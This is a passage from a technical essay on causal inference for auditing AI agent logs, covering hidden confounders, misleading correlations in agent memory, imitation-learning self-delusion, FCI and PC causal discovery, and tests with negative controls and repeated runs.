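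0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q, which gives **q = 0.45**.

The same calculation applies to machine 2, so a gambler who always plays the less tempting machine wins 45 per cent of the time. In simulations by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, standard bandit algorithms did no better than a coin flip, because they compared only the average payouts of the two machines. The authors propose choosing the action a that maximises

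E(Y(a) | intended action = x)

for the intention x that the agent has at that moment. With two actions, an analyst can work out these values from observational and randomised data together, as above. With more actions, the general method is to interrupt the agent just before it acts, record what it was about to do and then randomise what it actually does.

*Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) compares policies that use the intention with the best policy that an ordinary experiment can find. The best policy that uses the intention is never worse, because it can ignore the intention. It can be better only if the intention carries information about the reward. In Skalnes's example, a computer in a steering wheel senses which way the driver is about to turn and makes the final decision. For this to work, the computer must read the intention accurately,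 and the road must not change before the computer acts. A sequence of actions is more complicated, because the driver's second intention may depend on what the computer did with the first.

*Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) argues that overruling a patient or doctor is often impossible or unethical in medicine, and instead uses data on whether patients followed their assigned treatment. More recently, Bareinboim and colleagues' introduction to causal reinforcement learning also studies the trade-off between getting the best result and leaving the agent its autonomy. Overruling is easier with a software agent, because its harness can record a proposed action and carry out a different one.

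In the coding log, the agent's intention would predict success without changing the best decision, since a test adds 10 points whatever the difficulty. But suppose a test lowered the pass rate by 10 points for easy bugs, perhaps by using up time, and still raised it by 10 for hard ones. Then always writing a test and never writing one would both give a pass rate of 55 per cent, and a randomised experiment would find an average effect of zero. Letting the agent decide would give 58 per cent, because it tends to write tests for the hard bugs. A team that responded to the experiment by forcing either rule on the agent would lower the pass rate by three points.

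### Memories of earlier runs

Many agents keep notes on past runs and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to a new task. These notes matter to an audit because they influence what the agent does, so a log that omits them is missing an input. The agent also draws conclusions from them, and they seldom include everything it saw when it wrote them. If the coding agent's notes record that runs with a test usually failed, but not how hard the bugs were, the agent will reach the same wrong conclusion as an analyst reading the log, even though it had the missing information during those runs.

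*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tests how readily agents rely on misleading correlations in their memory records. The researchers plant these correlations in the records for four sets of tasks, including ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. In one example, the records show that agents that explored in a spiral tended to succeed. The intended explanation is that well-tuned agents both explore in spirals and succeed, but the records omit how well tuned each agent was. The researchers then ask the agent whether it should keep exploring in a spiral.

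They tried four memory systems with three language models. These are the ALFWorld results for one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, on ordinary tasks and on patterns that the benchmark labels "unmeasured confounding":

| Memory system | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Reliance on the misleading pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 7.3% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 61.8% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 68.3% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 73.7% |
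| AriGraph | 86.2% | 77.4% |

Memory made the agent better at its tasks and far more likely to rely on the planted patterns. Some of this increased reliance is expected, because an agent without memory never sees the planted records. The figures show that agents tend to accept correlations in their notes without asking what produced them, but they do not measure how often ordinary notes contain misleading correlations.

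It is also doubtful that all of these patterns come from hidden confounders. The researchers' algorithm builds a causal graph of the recorded variables and looks for correlated pairs with no causal path between them. If the graph contains a common cause, the algorithm labels the pair "explicit confounding". Otherwise, it labels the pair "unmeasured confounding". But a correlation may also lack a recorded explanation because the graph missed a real effect or because the memory kept only certain kinds of run. Exploring in a spiral might be a good way to find things, in which case the answer that the benchmark treats as a mistake would be correct.

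The researchers' checks on their labels are weakest for unrecorded confounders. For a recorded confounder, they test whether the correlation disappears when they condition on it or hold it fixed. They can't do either with an unrecorded confounder, so they substitute a recorded variable that it affects and note the remaining uncertainty. If conditioning on this substitute removes the whole correlation, as their rule requires, the records already contained enough information to adjust for the confounder. Otherwise, the cause remains unknown. In the spiral example, they report that the correlation with success persisted when they held exploration fixed, but exploration can't be correlated with success if it doesn't vary.

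The paper is right that errors in memory can reinforce themselves. An agent that acts on a misleading pattern writes a new note containing the same pattern, and may later retrieve that note as further support. The paper's remedy, CAMEL, adjusts the numerical representations that a memory system uses to find relevant notes. It subtracts from each one the average for all notes written in the same step, which removes whatever their shared context contributed. It also lowers the ranking of any note whose relevance seems to depend on context. With another model, Llama 4 Maverick, CAMEL reduced reliance on the "unmeasured confounding" patterns in ALFWorld from 57.6 to 38.3 per cent for G-Memory and from 61.8 to 42.5 per cent for AriGraph. A simpler precaution is to store with each note what the agent saw before it acted.

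### Data from experts and other agents

When the data come from another person or system, the audit has to list the information that source had. A human demonstrator may have background knowledge that no log contains. In the simulated sepsis data of Kausik and colleagues, the hidden information was whether a patient had diabetes. In a log of several agents working together, it could be another agent's plan.

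*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) points out that some confounders are hidden from the expert too. In its example, a program learns to set airline ticket prices by imitating an airline. The airline's experts know about seasonal patterns and outside events that are missing from the data. Fluctuating operating costs also change the final prices, but the experts don't know these costs when they set their profit margins. An audit of what the experts knew would find the seasonal patterns but miss the operating costs.

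The audit also needs to cover anything that can change an action after the agent has chosen it. For example, the coding agent may decide to write a test, but its harness may cancel the attempt when the test server is overloaded. If the overload also causes good fixes to fail their final tests, it is a hidden confounder, even though the agent never knew about it.

Shao and colleagues propose a remedy for this kind of disturbance. They assume that it adds to the action, averages zero and is unrelated to anything recorded k or more steps earlier. The recorded action aₜ is then the expert's choice plus noise. Simply predicting aₜ from the full history hₜ gives a biased answer, because the recent history contains traces of the noise. The older history hₜ₋ₖ does not, so they look for a policy π that satisfies

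E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0.

The older history serves as an instrumental variable, like the randomly assigned prompt in the coding example. When k has to be larger, the older history is less informative about the current situation and the estimate is less precise. The method finds the best imitation of the experts that is possible from the history alone, but it does not recover what they knew.

A model trained on experts' data can also go wrong when it starts to act for itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results learns that each box is chosen half of the time and that the chosen box always contains the prize. The model's predictions are perfect as long as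 the expert does the choosing.

Now the model has to choose. It picks a box at random, since it has no information about where the prize is. But if it treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. The correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*. They distinguish it from confounding in recorded data, but the graph has the same form, since the location of the prize influences both the expert's choice and the result. The correct calculation treats the model's own action as an intervention:

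P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = ½,

where θ is the location of the prize.

Over many steps, the error can prevent a model from learning. Ortega and colleagues simulated a bandit with five arms, of which the best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert chooses the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose that a model imitating this expert tries arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the choice as the expert's, it compares two explanations:

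- Arm 3 is the best, so the expert chose it with probability 0.6 and it failed to pay with probability 0.25. The product is 0.15.
- Another particular arm is the best, so the expert chose arm 3 with probability 0.1 and it failed to pay with probability 0.75. The product is 0.075.

A loss therefore doubles the odds that arm 3 is the best. If the model treated the choice as its own intervention, it would use only the probability of a loss, which is 0.25 if arm 3 is the best and 0.75 if it isn't, and the loss would divide those odds by three. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model treated its actions as the expert's, two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm. When it treated them as interventions, all three ended up mostly playing the best one. So few runs only illustrate the problem, which occurs because the model counts its own choice as evidence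 about which arm is best.

Language models learn from text whose writers knew things they didn't write down. If a model's own earlier statement is in its context, the model may treat it as though an informed person had written it, and repeat it with more confidence. Ortega and colleagues expect this to matter little when the rest of the context makes the situation clear, and more when the situation is ambiguous.

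Their remedy is to let the model act during training and then have an expert say what they would have done at that point. The training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, and the model's own action stays in the history as an intervention. This requires an available expert who knows the hidden information. Recordings alone are not enough, however many there are. If the model acts differently from the expert, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, and another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a task with a different θ.

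Logs should record who chose each action, because if a human sometimes takes over from the coding agent, the human's choices may depend on information that the agent never had.

### The brake light

In a well-known example from imitation learning, the misleading variable is in the data, although the problem looks like hidden confounding. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two neural networks that learn to drive by copying a human. One receives an image of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the human's actions well, but on the road only the network with the dashboard covered drives well. The other has learned to brake only when a dashboard light is on, and that light comes on when the driver brakes.

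The image shows everything that influenced the driver, including the pedestrian that the driver braked for. The light is a *nuisance variable*, meaning that it is correlated with the driver's actions but doesn't influence them. Drivers who are braking at one moment are usually still braking at the next, so the light caused by the earlier braking predicts the later braking. The earlier braking is a common cause of the light and the later braking, but it is also in the data. In Schulte and Poupart's example, by contrast, the tail light of the car in front influenced the driver but is missing from the data.

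The remedy is therefore to add an input when the tail light is missing, but to remove one when the brake light is misleading. De Haan and colleagues train a policy that can work with any subset of the inputs, then find the right subset by asking an expert what to do in selected situations or by running the policy with different subsets in the environment.

Accuracy on held-out data will not reveal the problem. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game in which one policy received the car's recent path and another did not. The policy that received the path predicted held-out human actions better, but it drove worse. It covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other policy, and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4.

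The example also differs in that de Haan and colleagues want to know what causes the driver's actions, whereas an analyst of the coding log wants to know the effects of the agent's actions. But for both questions, adding a recorded variable that the action affects can make the answer worse.

### A checklist for agent logs

1. Choose one action and one outcome. List everything in the agent's context when it chose: instructions, the task, files, tool results, retrieved notes and its own earlier reasoning.
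2. Add anything that could have changed the action afterwards, such as harness rules, timeouts or a human reviewer.
3. Record who or what chose each action, including the version of the language model. A newer version may both act differently and succeed more often.
4. Strike out what the fitted model receives, not everything that is in the log.
5. For each remaining item, check whether it varies between runs and whether it affects the outcome or reflects something that does.
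6. If an item can't be recorded, look for something it must pass through to influence the action, such as the agent's intended action or the probability of each choice. Check that every action still occurs at each value.
7. Mark the recorded variables that the action itself changes, and do not adjust for them.
8. Write down each confounder that remains, with the likely direction of its effect on the action and on the outcome.

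## Learning the causal graph when common causes may be missing

An audit works only if the analyst knows what inputs the agent received. When that is unclear, an algorithm can search for the causal graph by testing which recorded variables are independent. PC, the best-known algorithm of this kind, assumes that no common cause is missing (causal sufficiency). A related algorithm, FCI, drops that assumption and can sometimes show that two variables share an unrecorded cause.

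### From independence tests to arrows

Suppose X and Y are each linked to Z but not to each other. If X causes Z and Z causes Y (X → Z → Y), or if Z causes both (X ← Z → Y), then X and Y are correlated overall but independent among cases with the same value of Z. If X and Y both cause Z (X → Z ← Y), then Z is called a *collider*, and X and Y are independent overall but correlated among cases with the same value of Z.

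If the coding log records the randomly assigned prompt that recommends tests, then whether the agent writes a test is a collider, because both the prompt and the bug's difficulty influence it. The prompt is unrelated to difficulty overall, but among runs with a test, 73 per cent of those with the prompt were on hard bugs, compared with 93 per cent of those without it.

Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, describe how PC uses these patterns:

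1. Link every pair of variables.
2. For each linked pair, look for a set of neighbouring variables that makes the two independent, starting with the empty set. If there is one, remove the link and record the set.
3. Wherever X and Y are both linked to Z but not to each other, check whether Z was in the set that separated them. If it was not, Z is a collider, so draw X → Z ← Y.
4. Give each remaining link a direction if the other direction would create a new collider or a cycle.

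PC relies on causal sufficiency when it treats the links that survive step 2 as causal. If the data contained every common cause, conditioning on the right variables would remove any link due only to common causes. If one is missing, conditioning on the recorded variables cannot remove the link it creates, and PC wrongly treats the remaining correlation as an effect of one variable on the other.

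### A hidden common cause, worked by hand

Suppose that writing a test has no effect, so the agent fixes 80 per cent of easy bugs and 30 per cent of hard ones with or without a test. The log records the prompt (W), the test (A), faults in the test server (Z) and the outcome (Y), but not the bug's difficulty (U). The true graph is W → A ← U → Y ← Z. The pass rates below are averages over runs with and without faults.

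| Pair | What the log shows | Link |
|---|---|---|
| W and A | Tests in 65% of runs with the prompt and 35% without | Stays |
| A and Y | 40% pass with a test and 70% without | Stays |
| Z and Y | Faults lower the pass rate | Stays |
| W and Y | 55% pass with or without the prompt | Removed |
| W and Z | Unrelated | Removed |
| A and Z | Unrelated | Removed |

This leaves the chain W – A – Y – Z. W and Y were independent without conditioning on A, so step 3 makes A a collider and draws W → A ← Y. A and Z were independent without conditioning on Y, so step 3 also makes Y a collider and draws A → Y ← Z. PC's rules therefore orient the link between A and Y in both directions.

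No causal graph over these four variables alone could produce this pattern. Unless one of the tests was wrong, the conflict is evidence that a common cause is missing. Software that keeps only one of the two arrows discards that evidence.

FCI begins in the same way but puts a circle, meaning "undetermined", at both ends of every link, as *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) sets out. It also searches more widely for separating sets, because when variables are hidden, the right set may include variables that are not neighbours of either one. Here the wider search removes nothing more. The collider rule then places an arrowhead at the collider and leaves the mark at the far end alone. Applying it to both A and Y gives

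W o→ A ↔ Y ←o Z.

The two-headed edge means that neither A nor Y causes the other and that they share a hidden common cause. FCI correctly found this without any data on difficulty.

### How time order can hide the confounder

An analyst of trajectories knows that the agent acted before the outcome, and would naturally add the constraint that Y can't cause A. With PC, this constraint resolves the conflict by making the link A → Y. The final graph, W → A → Y ← Z, wrongly attributes the whole 30-point gap in pass rates to the test.

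Time order shows that a later variable didn't cause an earlier one, but the two may still share a common cause. The PC algorithm can't represent a common cause that isn't in the data, so it points the edge from the earlier variable to the later one. Nearly everything in a trajectory has a time stamp, so the conflicting edge directions that could have exposed the confounder may never appear.

The mistake can still be detected. The graph W → A → Y implies that the prompt and the outcome are independent among runs with the same action. But in this log, runs with a test passed 43 per cent of the time if they had the prompt and 34 per cent if they did not. Checking a finished graph against the independences it implies is a standard use of independence tests, and it is worth doing whenever the arrows come from time order.

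FCI can use time order safely, because ruling out Y → A puts an arrowhead at Y, where the two-headed edge already has one. If the log contained only A and Y, as the original coding log did, FCI would return A o→ Y, which leaves open whether A affects Y.

### Reading FCI's output

FCI outputs a *partial ancestral graph*, which represents every causal graph that fits the same independences. Reiser (2022), in *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders*, explains the marks at the ends of each edge. An arrowhead means the variable it touches does not cause the other one, a plain end means it does, and a circle means the tests don't determine whether it does.

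| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → Y | A causes Y, perhaps indirectly. They may also share a hidden cause. |
| A ↔ Y | Neither causes the other. They share a hidden cause. |
| A o→ Y | Y does not cause A. A may cause Y, they may share a hidden cause, or both. |
| A o–o Y | The tests do not settle either end. |

The ordinary arrow in the first row does not mean that the effect is free of confounding. None of the edges gives the size of an effect.

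These readings assume that the log is not a selected sample, such as one that keeps only finished runs. *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2012) shows that the original FCI finds every arrowhead that the independences determine but misses some plain ends. With additional rules, it finds everything that independence tests can reveal. Resolving the remaining circles therefore requires other evidence, such as an experiment or knowledge of how the agent works.

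The two-headed edge in the example appeared only because the test had no effect. In the original coding log, a test adds 10 percentage points to the pass rate, so the prompt (W) changes the outcome (Y) by changing the action (A). Runs with the prompt pass 61.5 per cent of the time and runs without it 58.5 per cent. Conditioning on the action doesn't remove this association, because the action is a collider between the prompt and difficulty. FCI therefore keeps an edge between W and Y and returns A o→ Y, with no two-headed edge to reveal the hidden confounder, which is still present.

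An analyst who knows that the prompt can affect the outcome only through the action could still detect confounding, because any association between the prompt and the outcome that remains after conditioning on the action must come from it.

### Faithfulness and reliable tests

FCI still assumes *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only when the graph's structure makes them so, not because effects happen to cancel. Suppose a test raised the pass rate by 30 points, from 60 to 90 per cent on easy bugs and from 10 to 40 per cent on hard ones. With the agent's usual habits, runs with a test would pass 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50 per cent of the time, and runs without one 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50 per cent. Both PC and FCI would remove the link between A and Y and miss a large effect.

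Exact cancellation is a coincidence, but near-cancellation is enough to make a test on a finite log give the wrong result. Near-cancellation is also quite plausible for capable agents, because they tend to take the most helpful actions on the tasks that are most likely to fail.

The test results must also be correct, which Averin and colleagues consider the most fragile assumption in practice. A test that wrongly finds dependence leaves a false link in the graph. One that wrongly finds independence removes a true link, and the collider rule can then produce wrong arrows elsewhere.

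In the original coding log, for example, FCI's result depends on detecting the 3-point difference in pass rates between runs with and without the prompt. A statistical test would usually detect it with 10,000 runs, but with 1,000 runs, a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level would miss it about five times in six. FCI would then remove the link between W and Y and typically return A ↔ Y, wrongly implying that writing a test has no effect.

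Conditioning on more variables weakens the tests. Ten yes-or-no variables divide a log into 1,024 groups, so 10,000 runs would leave fewer than ten per group on average. This problem affects FCI more than PC because FCI's wider search can involve more and larger conditioning sets.

### Versions for time series

Trajectories also contain variables that change slowly, such as the number of failing tests in a repository. Such a variable's past values predict most of its present value, so the influence of other variables is hard to detect. Runge (2020), in *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*, shows that PC can then remove a true link, which stops it from conditioning on the right variable and can lead it to keep a false link.

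Runge's algorithm, PCMCI+, reduces this problem by conditioning each test on the likely earlier causes of both variables. It uses time order to direct every link between time steps. But it assumes causal sufficiency, so it can draw an arrow between two variables that only share a hidden common cause, as PC did. In October 2026 Runge corrected the stopping rule for one of the algorithm's loops. The correction did not affect the main theorem or the published numerical results.

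*High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (Gerhardus and Runge, 2020) presents LPCMCI, an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. In one of its examples, two variables, X and Y, each depend on their own previous value and share a hidden cause. This is the same structure as the worked example above, with the previous value of X in place of the prompt and the previous value of Y in place of the server faults. These previous values let the algorithm identify X ↔ Y.

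Gerhardus and Runge tested LPCMCI on simulated systems in which 30 per cent of the variables were hidden. They measured recall, the share of correct edge marks that an algorithm finds. On autocorrelated data, LPCMCI's recall for links within a time step was more than 40 percentage points higher than that of earlier adaptations of FCI. Its recall for links between steps was 10 points higher.

LPCMCI's improvements are over weak competitors. When Reiser tested it on 4,000 simulated systems with 11 variables, three of them hidden, it did much better than guessing but remained far from the best possible result. It was worst at links between different variables across time steps, the links that matter most for the later effects of an action. *Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control* (2022) points out that even unlimited data often would not lead LPCMCI to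 a single graph.

A test on German rivers also had mixed results. Gerhardus and Runge used daily flows of the Iller, the Isar and the Danube. They measured the Danube downstream of where the Iller joins it but upstream of where the Isar does. With most settings, LPCMCI correctly found that the Iller affects the Danube. It also found a two-headed edge between the Iller and the Isar, which makes sense because the same weather affects both. But with some settings it also found that the Isar affects the Danube, which is impossible upstream of where they meet. Rain probably caused this error, even though LPCMCI is designed to allow for hidden causes.

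Agent logs are harder to analyze than river data for two reasons. Both algorithms assume that the same causal links hold at every time step, but the links in a coding agent's run may change as it moves from reading files to editing them. Most variables in such a log are also discrete, and Gerhardus and Runge found that on discrete data LPCMCI was no better than the earlier methods and got worse with more preliminary rounds.

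### World models learned from several agents

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) applies these ideas to agents that share an environment. Each agent's action depends on the environment's state and on an unrecorded intention, so causal sufficiency fails by construction. The aim is to learn how the environment responds to actions, regardless of what the agents intend.

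Ghosh adds random noise to the actions during data collection. With probability 1 − σ an agent follows its expert policy, and with probability σ it takes a random action. The effect of agent i's action on the next state is then

P(sₜ₊₁ | do(aᵢ), H) = Σ P(sₜ₊₁ | aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, H) P(a₋ᵢ | H),

where H is the recorded history, a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions at the same moment, and the sum is over those actions.

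Suppose two agents meet in a narrow corridor, and the first gets through only if the second waits. The second waits in half of all runs, but because they share a plan, it waits in 90 per cent of the runs where the first advances. In the raw data, advancing therefore works 90 per cent of the time. The formula gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 50 per cent, which is the success rate if someone makes the first agent advance regardless of the plan. Computing this rate requires some runs in which both agents advance, which the noise provides.

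Ghosh trained models on three simulated tasks and tested them on agents that behaved very differently from those in the training data. As σ rose, PCMCI+ recovered more accurate graphs and the models' prediction errors fell, by up to a factor of 100 on a navigation task.

Across 1,240 trained models, graph error and prediction error had a correlation of 0.59 within comparable groups. One type of model never received a graph, yet its prediction errors had a correlation of 0.69 with the error of the graph recovered from its training data. When Ghosh held the noise level σ fixed, the overall correlation fell to −0.01. The noise was a common cause that had improved both the graphs and the predictions. The paper's account of this analysis isn't entirely consistent, because it lists σ among the things already held fixed within each group. Even so, the result for the models without a graph is good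 evidence against the idea that better graphs led to better predictions.

Graphs did help in some cases. In one test, the models received only part of the state and the room was longer than in training. In the part of the room that the training data covered, Ghosh's main model, which uses a graph, had about half the error of the model without one. Compared with that same model, two other models with a graph had 20 to 25 per cent less error, but another had 2.7 times as much. Deliberately corrupting the graphs made predictions worse in every group of environments.

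More noise did not help the models generalize to new layouts. When Ghosh rearranged the space, the median error was 1.9 times the error on the training layout at σ = 0.01 and 5.3 times at σ = 0.99. The ratio may be higher at σ = 0.99 partly because the error on the training layout was lower.

### The assumption about intentions

Ghosh's proof assumes that, given the recorded history and everyone's actions, intentions have no further influence on the next state. This assumption rules out the hardest kind of confounding. If intentions affect the next state only through recorded actions, then conditioning on all of those actions is enough, and the noise is needed only to make sure that every combination of actions occurs. Ghosh's error bound is consistent with this reading. It includes no measure of hidden confounding, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(Nσ), where N is the number of recorded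 transitions, because Nσ determines how often each action appears in each state.

The coding log breaks the assumption, because difficulty also affects the outcome directly. Suppose that the team made a fraction σ of the choices at random but didn't record which ones. The bias would shrink from −0.30 to −0.30(1 − σ), and the estimated effect would be

0.10 − 0.30(1 − σ).

If half the choices were random, the estimate would still be −0.05. It would have the right sign only if more than two-thirds of them were random. If the team recorded which choices were random, it could avoid this problem by comparing only those runs.

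The same difficulty can arise between agents. One agent may intend to avoid a file because it knows the file is broken, and the broken file also affects the outcome directly. The agent may also send a message or change a setting that the log omits. In either case, conditioning on the recorded actions isn't enough.

Ghosh chose PCMCI+ over LPCMCI because the neural network needs a definite list of inputs, and the circles in LPCMCI's partial ancestral graph leave some causal relations undetermined. PCMCI+ requires causal sufficiency, which does not hold here, so Ghosh also assumes that physical effects take at least one time step and that intentions create false links only within a step, then deletes all links within a step. But an agent's goal often lasts for many steps, so it can create false links between one agent's earlier action and another's later one. Deleting the links within a step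 would not remove these.

### Do robust agents already have a causal model?

If a capable agent must already have learned a causal model, perhaps an analyst could get the graph from the agent instead of the log. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent whose *regret* stays low under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Regret is how far an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. For an agent with no regret, the model is exact.

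The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose 20 per cent of bugs are hard, and an agent has to guess whether a bug is hard without seeing it. Someone then replaces a fraction q of the bugs with hard ones and tells the agent q. The share of hard bugs becomes q + 0.2(1 − q), which passes one half at q = 0.375, so the best guess switches from "easy" to "hard" there. An observer who knew only this switching point could calculate the original 20 per cent. Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all environments, enough of these switching points determine the whole graph and its probabilities. In simulations with two hidden variables, they recovered the causal structure from agents' decisions, with more errors when the agents had more regret.

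The theorem treats hidden variables differently from the algorithms above. It assumes that the full set of environment variables is causally sufficient, which is always possible if the set is large enough. The agent doesn't have to observe all of these variables, but it has to perform well under interventions on any of them, including those it can't observe, and a high pass rate in a log isn't evidence that it does.

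The proof also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't change the environment that determines its reward, such as guessing a bug's difficulty. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks in which the decision does change that environment, such as editing code. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result for agents that pursue goals over several steps. It also finds that an optimal agent concerned only with immediate outcomes doesn't need to learn how its actions change the environment.

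Neither result solves the problem of a confounded log. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, so by their theorem it can't be robust to all these changes either. An agent trained only on the coding log couldn't tell whether writing a test helps.

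## Testing for hidden confounding with repeated, replayed and randomised runs

The coding log alone can't show whether ignorability holds, because models with and without a hidden confounder fit it equally well.

Extra variables sometimes help, as with FCI, but only if they have the right relationships with the action and the outcome, so an analyst usually needs another kind of data. *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) proves that data from several environments, such as several hospitals, can reveal hidden confounding. Agent developers can also run the same task again, restart a run from the middle or choose an action at random. The table lists the tests from weakest to strongest.

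| Extra data | Confounders it can reveal | Confounders it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome that the action can't affect | Those that also affect this outcome | Those that don't |
| Repeated runs of the same task | Features of the task | Events during a run |
| One run continued with and without the action | Anything in the saved state | Anything the saved state leaves out |
| Runs with a randomly chosen action | Any | Those with effects too small for the number of runs |

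### Negative controls

A *negative control outcome* is something that the action can't affect but the suspected confounders can. Suppose an older agent had tried to fix the same bugs a month earlier, and had fixed 60 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones. It would then have fixed 28 per cent of the bugs for which the newer agent wrote a test, and 52 per cent of the others. The newer agent can't have affected these earlier results, so the gap of 24 percentage points shows that the two groups of bugs differed before it started.

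*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a valid control outcome. The action must not affect it, and it must have the same confounders as the outcome of interest. Faults in the test server meet only the first condition. They are unrelated to difficulty, so they would be equally common in runs with and without a test, and the analyst would miss the confounding.

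A control that only weakly reflects the confounder can also fail to detect it. If the older agent had fixed 22 per cent of easy bugs and 20 per cent of hard ones, the expected gap would be 1.2 points. Even with 10,000 runs, a test at the usual 5 per cent level would miss this gap about two times in three, while the bias in the main estimate would still be 30 points. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that a small bias in the control may accompany a large one in the main estimate. They also note that opposing biases can cancel in the control, and that a gap can have other causes, such as measurement error or how runs entered the log. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what counts as a null result.

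Subtracting the control's gap of −0.24 from the log's estimate of −0.20 corrects the estimate only partly. The result, +0.04, has the right sign but is less than half the true effect. The subtraction assumes that difficulty affects both outcomes equally, but difficulty lowers the older agent's pass rate by 40 points and the newer agent's by 50.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold review a method that doesn't need this assumption, the *control outcome calibration approach*. It assumes instead that, among bugs with the same potential outcome, the newer agent's choice is unrelated to the older agent's result. This fails in the coding log, because whether a fix would pass is only a rough guide to a bug's difficulty. The method's formula would give a pass rate with a test of 144 per cent, which is impossible and so reveals the failed assumption. A wrong but plausible rate would not have revealed it.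 Negative controls are therefore more reliable for detecting confounding than for removing it.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Suppose the coding agent had attempted every bug twice, with no memory of the other attempt. Among runs in which it wrote a test, 43 per cent would pass if it also wrote one in its other attempt at the same bug, compared with 65 per cent if it didn't. Writing a test in one run can't affect the other run, so the difference must come from the bug.

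Karlsson and Krijthe's theorem covers a more general case. Under their assumptions, hidden confounding exists exactly when one unit's action helps predict another unit's outcome in the same environment, after conditioning on the second unit's own action and both units' recorded confounders. The environments could be repositories. The theorem assumes that how the agent chooses actions and how outcomes arise vary independently across environments. That assumption would fail if developers asked for tests mainly in repositories with strict test suites, and the statistical test could then indicate a hidden confounder even though adjusting for the repository would be enough.

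Repeated runs can also remove the confounding, even if the analyst doesn't know which bugs were hard. With two attempts at each bug, the agent would write a test in exactly one attempt for 32 per cent of easy bugs and 32 per cent of hard bugs. On those bugs, the runs with a test would pass 65 per cent of the time and the runs without one 55 per cent, so comparing them gives the true effect of +10 points.

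This works only for confounders that stay the same between attempts. If the confounder is an overloaded test server and overloads occur independently in each run, neither comparing attempts nor checking the other run's action would reveal it.

### Task difficulty in real logs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated runs to examine what failure predictors detect. Researchers usually score these predictors by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

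Their opening example has two tasks from the Django software project. An agent attempted each task ten times and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the run gives every attempt at the first task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9. There are ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the failure is on the harder task and the success on the easier one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
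- In 1 pair, the failure is on the easier task and the success on the harder one, so the predictor ranks them wrongly.
- In 18 pairs, both runs are on the same task, so the scores tie and count as 9.

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task it is 0.5, because the predictor can't tell which attempts will fail.

In a full benchmark, almost all pairs compare runs from different tasks. One of the study's collections has 80,036 runs by three Llama-3 models on 3,591 software tasks. A predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945 but exactly 0.500 within task. One that used the first five turns of each run reached 0.686 pooled but only 0.543 within task.

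The comparison has to hold the model fixed as well as the task. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) assigned the same difficulty to every task in 17 benchmarks and still obtained an AUROC of 0.715, because their scores included each agent's overall ability.

These results show that task difficulty is strongly related to the outcome, and that relationship is one of the two factors in the bias formula. The other factor is how much difficulty differs between runs with and without a given action, which has to be measured for each action. In one of the study's collections, the number of tokens a run had used after a fixed number of turns strongly predicted failure across tasks, but its AUROC within task was only 0.502 to 0.503. A team that took the pooled pattern as causal might cap run length without reducing failures.

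Knowing which tasks are hard still helps decide where to use computing time. In the study's simulations, choosing tasks by difficulty and expected computing time solved up to 3.5 times as many tasks as taking them in turn. Stopping unpromising runs early would have helped only if the monitor flagging them had a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, and the early monitors tested had 0.50 to 0.55.

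### Does using the usual tools cause success?

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, uses repeated runs to argue that agents fail because they drift away from the usual way of solving a task. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. Lee kept the 515 model-task pairs that had both a success and a failure, and could analyse 488 of them.

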